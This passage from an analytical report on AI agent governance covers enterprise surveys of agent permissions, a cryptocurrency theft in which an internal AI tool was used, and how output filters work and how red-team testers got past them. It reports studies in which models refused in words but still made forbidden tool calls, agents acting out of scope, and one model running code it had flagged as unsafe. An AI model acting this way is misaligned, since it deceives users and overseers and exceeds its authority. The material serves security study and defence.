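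Better evidence of what legislators intended will come after December 2027, when authorities can start to inspect high-risk systems under Annex III. If inspectors ask to see what a system can do and try its stop function, legislators probably meant human oversight to work in practice. If inspectors accept an organizational chart, companies will learn that a chart is enough, even if no legislator intended that. Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that policymakers explain openly what they expect. This would be awkward for AI safety, since a regulator can hardly announce that human oversight is a formality. But silence would also do harm, mainly to newcomers and small firms, which are the least likely to know which rules insiders treat as formalities.

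## Enterprise surveys: written policies and unenforced agent permissions

Inspections of high-risk systems under the AI Act are at least a year away, and they probably won't cover the retailer's assistant. Most of the public evidence about what companies let their agents do comes from surveys of IT and security managers, many of them paid for by security vendors. The results of the 2026 surveys are broadly consistent. Managers report confidence in their agents, but far fewer report having the controls that would justify it.

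Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an industry analyst firm, conducted the most detailed survey for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agentic AI.

### How an agent ends up with too much access

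Agents probably end up with more access than they need through small decisions that make sense at the time, and rarely because a company decides to give them excess access. Suppose the retailer now wants an agent for its IT help desk, which would be a typical choice. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 56.4% of the organizations EMA surveyed used agents for help-desk work, compared with 37.6% for software development.

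SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that nearly 11% of organizations in the EMA survey give agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them. For example, an engineer who builds a pilot in a week might run the agent under her own login because getting it a separate account would take even longer. If she is an administrator, the agent can do anything an administrator can. Almost 9% of organizations in the survey have no consistent process for deciding what permissions an agent gets.

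The pilot resets passwords well, and colleagues ask whether it could also order laptops and look up employees' managers. The engineer connects it to the purchasing system and the staff directory, which she can do quickly with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Roughly 14% of organizations don't restrict such connections. Most keep an approved list, but only 49% of those have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it.

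People now rely on the pilot, so someone should review it. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes a report by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Some of these organizations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the AWS report describes the effect of such a policy as "pushing it underground". The help-desk agent can then go live without anyone's approval. In the EMA survey, chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments, and security chiefs approved 15.8%.

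Narrowing the agent's access later is harder than limiting it at the start, because nobody has a list of the permissions it really uses, and removing the wrong one would stop the help desk. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says organizations don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to lock the agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

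Eventually the retailer buys a commercial help-desk product and drops the agent. The engineer closes the project, but the agent's keys to the purchasing system and the directory still work. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that about 30% of agent pilots in the EMA survey had stalled indefinitely or ended, and that EMA found many of them had credentials and production access that nobody had cleaned up. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalls, so some companies have probably stopped using an agent because it was risky but left its access in place.

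An agent can also have too much access without any of these steps, because ordinary employees do. Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organizations with 500 or more employees. According to *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026), 41% left sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, open to all staff, and 35% said former employees' files remained available to active users. If a salary spreadsheet sits unnoticed in an open folder, an assistant that searches everything its user can open may find it the first time somebody asks about pay. Only 43% of the organizations had completed a thorough permissions review before deploying such tools.

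### What companies reported on the six questions

Two more surveys are relevant to the six questions about an agent's authority. Zorz reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked what organizations do when an agent exceeds its scope. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported further results from that survey. The table pairs answers that most organizations gave with related answers that fewer gave.

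| Question | Widely reported | Less widely reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the agent? | 86.7% require a unique identity for every agent | 54.5% enforce the requirement | EMA |
| What can it reach? | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no excess access | 32.7% provision least privilege | EMA |
| What can it reach? | 91% are confident they can see which agents are active and what those agents can reach | 22% have a formal policy on what agents may access | Syskit |
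| What may it do there? | 66% have guardrails that define agents' boundaries | 11% automatically block an action outside the agent's scope | Cloud Security Alliance |
| What goes on record? | 84% claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes | The survey of 1,100 |
| How fast can someone stop it? | 92% are confident that their governance frameworks can keep pace with agentic AI | 32.2% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, automatically | EMA |

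The identity figures are the best measure of decoupling between policy and practice in any of these surveys, because they cover both the rule and its enforcement. Unique identities are enforced by 54.5% of organizations, and another 32.2% said they require them but don't enforce the rule consistently, which is more than a third of the organizations that have the rule. If anything, the true share may be higher, because managers would be tempted to say that they enforce their own rules.

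The gap on access is wider, but not all of it is decoupling. Only 22% of the organizations in Syskit's survey had a formal policy on what agents may access. Organizations without one aren't decoupling policy from practice, because they have no access policy to carry out. The retailer is in this position, since its AI policy doesn't cover what the assistant's password opens. Many companies, then, have responded to the pressure to govern AI by writing a general policy but not the specific one that would limit an agent.

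An agent that nobody knows about is also hard to limit. In the EMA survey, 47% of organizations had no reliable inventory of their agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments.

Even an accurate list of permissions can go out of date. Only 34.2% of organizations in the EMA survey evaluate an agent's authorization when it attempts an action. The others rely on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. Suppose that in March the retailer gives its help-desk agent permission to reset passwords, when the agent serves only shop staff. In June the agent starts serving head office too, and an attacker persuades it to reset the finance director's password. The March permission still allows this. A check at the time of the action could block the reset, but only if someone had written a rule about whose passwords the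 agent may reset.

Eleven percent of organizations automatically block actions outside an agent's scope, and another 38% require human approval, which also holds the action until someone decides. The 11% figure alone therefore understates how many organizations have a control that can stop such actions. Another 24% only log the action, which does not prevent it.

Most of the 1,100 respondents thought it more important to restrict AI's access than to foresee every possible attack. But only a quarter of them named explicit permissions for agents as one of their two main controls, which put that answer last. Zorz calls this contrast odd. Guardrails, which Zorz defines as instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, along with human oversight and containment from outside. Respondents could choose only two controls, so the question measures emphasis, and a company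 with good allow-lists might have named two others. The ranking is still worrying because guardrails work only if the model follows them. In the past year, about a quarter of the organizations had an agent connect to a system without security approval, and about a quarter had one start an unapproved action.

Of these respondents, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change the live systems a business runs on without anyone checking its work. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports similar answers from 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five categories of AI, more than half said their systems could work without routine review or human approval. Approvals are under strain because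 87% of respondents in the same survey wanted faster authorization for AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective control.

Removing approval prompts does little to reduce safety if people click "allow" without reading them. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organizations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and keep human review for riskier actions. This is sensible if firm limits on access replace the approvals. But 62% of Zorz's respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, so many companies seem to have given agents more freedom before setting those limits.

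Two surveys that asked different questions about audit records got similar results. In one, 49% of organizations could audit every action. In the EMA survey, just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, so at most 54% could. Syskit found a much wider gap on access records. 83% said they know exactly who can access sensitive data at any given moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an external auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. An hour is a demanding deadline, but a company that needs a day to work out who has access can hardly know it at any given moment.

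In the EMA survey, 54.5% of organizations needed hours and manual work to contain an agent's out-of-scope action. About 8% would catch it only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after measurable damage. Seven of the 202 organizations most often heard about such actions first from a customer or partner. Companies also seem to neglect cancelling agents' credentials even when they have plenty of time, judging by the abandoned pilots.

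Consulting firms report similar findings. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded in September that organizations' processes and controls weren't keeping pace with their deployment of autonomous systems. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, 21% said their organizations had a mature governance model for agents.

### Confident without least privilege

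EMA's headline result is that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access, while 32.7% gave agents least privilege. These percentages alone don't show how many people were confident without having the control, but they do set a minimum. If all 202 respondents answered both questions, 6% weren't confident and 67.3% didn't provision least privilege. Even if everyone in the 6% also lacked least privilege, that leaves:

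67.3 − 6 = 94 + 67.3 − 100 = 61.3%

At least 61.3% of respondents (about 124 people), and at most 67.3%, were confident that their agents had no excess access but had not restricted them to least privilege.

SecureWorld's breakdown makes this less dramatic. The 94% consists of 48.5% who were "very confident" and 45.5% who were only "somewhat confident". By the same calculation, at least 15.8% of organizations (48.5 + 67.3 − 100), or about one in six, were very confident without having the control. The real share could be much higher.

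The largest group within the 67.3%, making up 38.1% of all respondents, gives agents broad standing access and reviews it periodically. Some of these respondents may sincerely think their agents need all of that access, and an agent that looks for faults in a large codebase could need it. The remaining groups have a less apparent basis for confidence: 7.9% of respondents rarely or never review the broad access they give, nearly 11% give agents the deployer's permissions, and almost 9% have no consistent process. Together they make up about 28% of respondents. By the same arithmetic, at least 22% of all respondents were in one of these three groups and still at least somewhat confident. This smaller number is probably the better measure of unfounded confidence.

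Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, told SecureWorld that confidence of this kind is usually "measuring compliance, not cyber", because people follow a workflow, agree to a list of prohibitions and assume that this makes them secure. Cequence benefits from that diagnosis, but it closely matches Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations that rely on confidence and good faith. Managers gain little legitimacy by reassuring a pollster, so most of them probably believe what they said.

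A sample of 202 is also subject to sampling error. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.327 and n = 202, it is about 6.5 percentage points, which would put the share of organizations with least privilege between roughly 26% and 39%, a minority even at the top of that range.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula covers only random sampling error. People who agree to answer questions about agent security may differ from those who don't. Each respondent also answers for a whole organization, and nearly 40% of the organizations ran more than 20 agents. A manager who has tightly limited 12 of 20 agents must choose one answer, and two honest managers in that position could choose differently. A sample a hundred times larger would cut the margin to about 0.65 points but wouldn't fix either problem.

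### How much weight the surveys can bear

Most of the sponsors sell the control that their survey finds missing. EMA recommends checking an agent's authorization when it acts, and its sponsor, Cequence, sells a platform for controlling what agents do. Syskit finds that companies don't review Microsoft 365 permissions, and sells software for governing Microsoft 365. Rubrik's survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders found that 86% expect agents to outpace their organization's guardrails within a year. Rubrik sells software that monitors agents and undoes their mistakes.

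A survey's sponsor can influence the results without falsifying anything, because it helps choose the questions and picks the headline. The headline "94% confident, 33% least privilege", for example, includes people who were only somewhat confident in the first figure but counts only the strictest of several arrangements in the second. Comparing the 48.5% who were very confident with the 32.7% who had least privilege would have been just as fair and much less striking.

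Respondents have the opposite interest from the sponsors, since they are describing their own work and want it to look competent. They may also not know the answer. In Rubrik's survey, 23% claimed full visibility into the agents in their environments, and Rubrik's own report calls this a likely overestimate. The comparable figures are 84% in the survey that Zorz describes and 91% in Syskit's. The samples differ, but much of the spread probably comes from the word "full". Nobody knows whether the sponsors' bias or the respondents' bias is larger, so the real situation could be better or worse than the headlines suggest.

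The reported share of organizations with policies also depends heavily on who answers. In a survey of European businesses commissioned by AWS, which included small and medium-sized ones, 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use. In Stanford's survey of business leaders, nearly nine in ten organizations had responsible-AI policies.

The incident figures are the weakest part of this evidence. In the EMA survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access", in TechInformed's wording. That includes 29% who reported measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36% who caught the action before it did material harm. SecureWorld presents the 29% as a share of the affected organizations, but the two figures add up to 65%, so both must be shares of all respondents.

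*Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the agent-security vendor Zenity, found that nearly half of organizations had reported a security incident related to agents. Only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. In Stanford's 2025 survey, by contrast, only 8% of organizations reported having had any AI incident at all. Agents became more common between the surveys, but differences this large must also come from what people count. For example, an agent exceeds its permissions whether it opens one folder too many or wipes a database.

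A company that never decided what its agent should do will find it hard to notice when the agent exceeds its "intended scope", while a company with a precise allow-list and good logs will notice every attempt. Better-managed companies could therefore report more violations, so the 65% figure is poor evidence of whether weak permissions cause harm. Comparing impact between organizations with and without least privilege would be far more useful, though the comparison would be rough with 202 respondents.

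There doesn't yet seem to be a regulator's review or public dataset of measured permissions to check these answers against. A company can measure excess permissions by listing those an agent's credentials carry and checking its logs to see which ones the agent used over three months. The unused permissions are candidates for removal. Measurements from even fifty companies would be more useful than another survey of a thousand managers.

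Some evidence suggests, however, that reviews do affect deployments. In the EMA survey, 67.8% of respondents said that a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped an agent deployment. 24x7 reports that Apono, which sells software for managing privileged access, found that 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. This result also comes from a vendor, and the figure is suspiciously high. Still, reviews that stop projects are more than a formality. They seem to have much more effect before an agent goes live than afterwards, which fits the finding that only a third of organizations check authorization when an agent acts.

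The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Across surveys with different sponsors and samples, far more respondents express confidence in their agents than report specific limits on them, and many admitted to embarrassing failures. Most large companies that use agents probably don't limit them to the access they need, but the surveys can't establish whether the share that does is closer to 20% or 40%.

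### The Binance theft

Surveys can't show how excess access turns into a loss. An incident at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, shows one route in some detail. In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from it, and on 3 November the company published an incident report. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence:

- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets used a search engine to look for a developer tool and downloaded one that had malware in it. Binance noticed, gave him a new computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom.
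- **September:** A supposed project director at a company that didn't exist contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer agreed to download a coding test. It contained malware.
- **20 October:** The attackers used this engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
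- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the wallet-signing service, the system that authorizes transfers out of the exchange's wallets. Within four minutes they had drained 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets connected to the internet. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to lock its systems and freeze withdrawals, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

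People disagreed early on about how much AI had to do with the attack. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, wrote in an *AI & Law* column published the day before Binance's report that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, because they had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. Lee also noted Binance's statement that no private keys, the secret codes that control cryptocurrency, had leaked. Apparently the attackers didn't need to steal the keys once they could get the signing service to use them.

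Futurism, a technology news site, gave a different explanation in the headline of an article by Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. The events Constantin reports give the headline's explanation little support, since the infections came from a search result and a fake recruiter's test.

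Ori Segal, who runs a company that makes software to detect suspicious activity on video calls, took almost the opposite view from Lee. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argued that the victim's AI was the new element in the attack. The attackers otherwise relied on a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, none of which "required a model," he said.

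Segal's account fits the published facts best. The AI tool appears at one step, when the attackers moved from one engineer's computer to the systems of two wallet developers. That step mattered because it brought them close to the money. But the published accounts don't explain what the tool could do or why it could help someone reach colleagues' computers. It may have had far more access than its task required, or it may have been a convenience to attackers who would have found another way in. The second possibility deserves some weight because they had already spent more than four months on the attack. The overly broad deployment permission is a more familiar failure, and it can occur at a company that doesn't use AI.

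AI may also have contributed indirectly. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that on 28 November He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, said the company had loosened some permissions that year during its push to adopt AI. If those included the permissions that the attackers exploited, the hurry to adopt AI did more damage than the AI tool itself. The reported remark doesn't establish this, but it fits how access accumulates around a successful pilot, where each exception helps someone get work done and nobody later revokes it.

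Binance's security was at least partly effective. The company caught the June infection and responded in the standard way, and it said it had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea that year. EconoTimes also describes a "zero-trust" framework at Binance that keeps departments separate. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access just for being inside the company's network. If Binance had that framework before the theft, loosening permissions while keeping the framework would be a clear case of policy-practice decoupling.

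According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026), Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. It now plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require and to bring in three outside security companies as auditors. Those auditors could settle much of the argument about AI if Binance lets them publish what the internal tool could access, who approved that access, and whether anyone had reviewed it since.

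## What output filters stop, and what red-team tests show they miss

In one of the surveys, managers ranked guardrails near the top of their controls for AI and explicit permissions last. Output filters are similar to those guardrails, and a company can buy one, switch it on and show it to customers. AI developers have published detailed measurements of how well filters work, and they work very well against some harms. How much a filter lowers an organization's total risk depends on how much of that risk comes from text the filter can recognize.

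### How a filter decides

A filter scores text and compares the score with a threshold. It is usually a smaller AI model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. When someone types a request to the retailer's assistant, the filter estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the retailer has set the threshold at 0.8, the filter blocks a request that scores 0.97 and lets through one that scores 0.4. It then checks the assistant's reply in the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter with public model weights that returns only a safe or unsafe verdict and the policy category that scored highest. The company using the filter decides whether to block the text, route it elsewhere or have someone review it.

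Large developers use several stages, because running a good classifier on every conversation is expensive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. While the model writes, a very cheap test called a linear probe takes numbers from inside the model's own network, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up. A high total means that the conversation resembles the harmful examples. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring words, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it.
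2. If the total passes a first threshold, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier, a small language model that examines the answer together with the question. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it.
3. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the final score passes a second threshold, the system blocks the answer.

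For example, with invented numbers, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the threshold is zero, the answer goes through because the more thorough classifier outweighs the probe.

Any threshold a company sets trades missed harms against false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their filters to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, then used red-team tests to see what still got through. In a trial on real traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05%. Even at that rate, most flags can be false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. If 50 conversations in a million were dangerous and the system caught them all, 450 of the 500 conversations it flagged would be false alarms.

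Some users also get far more false alarms than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the system wrongly flagged 1.50% of a standard set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of an expert-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

A filter also covers only the harms its makers chose. Anthropic lists what its cybersecurity filter should block, such as ransomware and attacks on power systems, and what falls outside it, such as theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. Other filters cover some of the excluded harms.

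### Where the harm is in the text

Instructions for making a weapon are the strongest case for an output filter, because reading them is enough to give someone a dangerous ability. No limit on database access would prevent this. A filter that blocks the answer prevents the harm, at least from that model.

Anthropic reports that its first published filter of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) to 4.4% in automated tests. For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues had human testers try to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In roughly 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, the testers found one such vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight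 questions. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous generation of the filter in 695,000 attempts.

That is a fall of almost three-quarters in the rate per attempt, but the new rate is based on a single discovery. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, and the chance of one or none would have been e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain. The drop in extra computing is clearer, from about 23% for the first published version to about 1%, by Anthropic's figures. That makes the safeguard much easier to leave switched on.

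Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes more recent tests in which outside firms tried to get past the model's filters on hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline queries. Anthropic chose what to publish, but three separate firms got similar results.

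Determined testers with enough time usually find a way past a filter, but the best filters slow them down and often limit what they find. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and experts outside their bounty programme found methods that worked on all the questions against an intermediate version of the system.

Such protection can also block legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why legitimate requests are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that work could look like a request for help with a poison. By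 August the company had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, so Fable 5 isn't usable for professional drug research. A company that wanted only to appear safe would have had little reason to make its model less useful in this way.

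### Where the harm is in an ordinary command

The retailer's assistant should delete customers' data when they ask. But the command that deletes customer record 48213 is the same text whether the customer asked for it, an attacker asked for it, or the assistant confused two customers, so no filter threshold can separate these cases. Telling them apart requires facts outside the command, such as who asked, whose record it is, and whether the assistant had authority to delete it.

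A company can give a filter some of those facts and train it on actions as well as conversation. Anthropic does this in its coding tool, where one filter inspects incoming data for planted instructions and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. But a filter trained on text can do badly when a company applies it unchanged to actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested its agent-security system on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. With a text-trained classifier checking every action, the system blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of those errors, labelling routine file, email and web actions as attacks with complete confidence. When a different check handled the types of action that had caused problems, the system blocked none of the 50.

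So a filter can work exactly as its maker promised without reducing an agent's main risk. If the retailer bought it only to stop the assistant from insulting customers, there is no decoupling. But it is means-ends decoupling if the retailer presents the filter in its AI policy as the protection against harm from AI, and still relies on it after letting the assistant delete records.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

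Apart from using filters, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Companies present this training as evidence of safety, much as they do filters, and outsiders can check it just as easily by typing an alarming request into a chat window. Researchers have tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat also refuses to carry them out when it has tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models from early 2026 by giving them mock tools in six fields, including finance, law and drug research, and asking them to misuse the tools. Fixed rules checked every tool call for forbidden actions. In a third of the misuse runs, the models were instructed to verify that each action was authorized, yet 219 of these roughly 4,500 runs, or 5%, combined a refusal in the final reply with a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use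 instead, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the reply replaced personal data with placeholders while the tool call contained the real values, so a filter that checked only the reply would have missed them.

The scoring makes some of these cases look worse than they were. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the last reply, after all tool calls had ended, so their count includes a model that looked up patient records and then declined to reveal them. That is still a violation, but a milder one than exporting the records. The mock tools also returned all their data no matter what the model asked for, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden.

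Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the difference more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote each harmful request in one version for plain chat and in others for a model with tools. They tested five open-weight models and counted how often a model that had refused the chat version made an unsafe tool call for the matching request.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe tool call | Same, with added safety instructions |
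|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

A high refusal rate in chat predicts little here. Qwen and Llama refused equally often, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to take an unsafe action. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Similarly, Cartagena and Teixeira found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the best record in their test mainly because it often used no tools at all. In runs where a model did use a tool, none of the six models avoided forbidden calls more than about a quarter of the time.

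Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Earlier research had linked one pattern of this activity to refusal in chat. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then used no tool. The weaker pattern therefore partly explains the unsafe calls, but restoring it doesn't make a model use tools safely.

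These models were fairly small and were tested without memory or planning, and the chat and tool versions of a request differed in wording as well as in whether tools were available. Newer models do better. Without its production safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests in plain text. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7% when operating a computer. The three sets of requests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the results are consistent with the two studies.

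These findings show that safe text is weak evidence of safe action, which is a problem for any customer or regulator who judges an agent by talking to it. The findings do not measure output filters directly.

### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, an organization's agent would take 10 harmful actions a year without protection. Of these, 30% involve text that a filter could recognize, and the filter catches 90% of those. The organization could instead limit the agent's permissions so that 80% of the harmful actions become impossible.

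| Protection | Calculation | Harmful actions left per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Filter | 10 − (10 × 0.3 × 0.9) | 7.3 |
| Permission limits | 10 × (1 − 0.8) | 2 |
| Both, if independent | 7.3 × 0.2 | 1.46 |

A perfect filter would still leave 7 harmful actions. If the organization spent a year raising its catch rate from 90% to 100%, it could truthfully announce that the filter no longer misses anything, but it would prevent only 0.3 more harmful actions a year. The filter alone would match the permission limits only if about 89% of the harmful actions contained recognizable text (0.8 ÷ 0.9). That is realistic for a chatbot without tools, where nearly all the harm is in the text, but much less realistic for an agent that edits records.

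"Independent" means that the permission limits stop the same share of harmful actions whether or not the filter catches them. If the limits stop everything the filter would catch, the filter adds nothing and 2 harmful actions remain. If the filter catches exactly the actions that the limits allow, none remain. The calculation also counts every harmful action equally, although a wiped database is much worse than a rude email.

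### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A catch rate of 90% or 95% describes one attempt, and attackers can try again. If a filter blocks each attempt with probability d, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − d^k

If a filter blocks each attempt with probability d = 0.95, an attacker who makes k = 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting at least one through. Raising d to 0.99 lowers that chance to about 39%, and raising it to 0.999 lowers it to about 5%. A filter therefore needs a far higher block rate to stop persistent attackers than to catch occasional misuse.

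The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts don't affect one another, and that nobody bans the attacker or repairs the filter in the meantime. Actual results can differ widely from its predictions. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to hijack the model with planted instructions in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With filters on the incoming data, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 98% of scenarios, or 39 of the 40, but the attacker succeeded in only 18.

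The attempts clearly didn't all have the same chance of success. About 160 successes fell in those 18 scenarios, roughly nine in each, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 22. Differences like these make the formula overstate how many systems an attacker will eventually get into, while an attacker who learns from each failure makes it understate that number. A company can't tell from an average block rate whether its own agent resembles one of the 22 or one of the 18.

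Retrying helps an attacker much less against a permission limit, because the database will keep rejecting a forbidden deletion unless the attacker finds a mistake in the permissions or a different credential.

### Two penetration tests

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what agents can do when nobody has limited them. In 2025, this IBM Research team ran penetration tests on two proprietary agent products. In these red-team tests, security specialists try to break into a system as a real attacker would.

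One product was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in software projects. The testers had its code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a working copy in an isolated environment. They considered what an outsider could do with permission only to view a project's code and report bugs. That person could corrupt the assistant's proposed fixes and run their own programs on the computers that hosted it. From there the testers reached internal storage that held copies of other projects.

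The other product let customers build their own agents from ready-made tools. It ran customers' code with almost no restrictions, on machines that could connect to any outside address and that contained security certificates and details of internal systems. Data from one session remained in later ones. In one test, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also ran customers' code without involving the model, so no check on the model's text could have stopped that code.

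Both products gave their agents excessive privileges and unrestricted access to files and outgoing network connections. Their developers had considered security, however. Eykholt and colleagues asked what protections had been in place and learned of three.

- **Approval.** The bug-fixing assistant started only when a project's owner asked it to, and its developers held that the owner was thereby "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But owners couldn't reliably see everything that the assistant would read, so they were approving something they couldn't judge.
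- **A list of permitted commands.** The list went by the wording of a command, and some permitted commands could do far more than the developers had realized.
- **Existing cloud security.** The monitoring looked for suspicious outsiders. The agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, so the monitoring raised no alarm.

The problem with the approval rule resembles that of the user who clicks "allow" without reading, except that here even a careful reader could have missed the danger. The failed list of commands matters more for the argument about permissions because it was a sort of allow-list. Limiting which commands an agent may use is much weaker than limiting what any command can affect. Eykholt and colleagues recommend the stronger kind of limit, in which the operating system and network confine the agent to certain files and addresses whatever it tries to run. They also recommend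 checking the agent's inputs and outputs and keeping better logs of its activity.

Even good limits are hard to set correctly. The same team examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had added allow-lists in many places, but the rules applied at four levels with a complicated order of precedence, and users could easily weaken them by mistake. By default, its main session ran outside any protected environment, with all the permissions of the person who installed it. An organization therefore has to achieve the 80% in the illustrative calculation and check that it has done so, and it could easily end up with much less.

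Tests of two products can't show how common such weaknesses are, and both tests are more than a year old. But the products were commercial systems from teams with formal review processes, and a text filter would have done little about most of what the testers found.

### What a red-team test can prove

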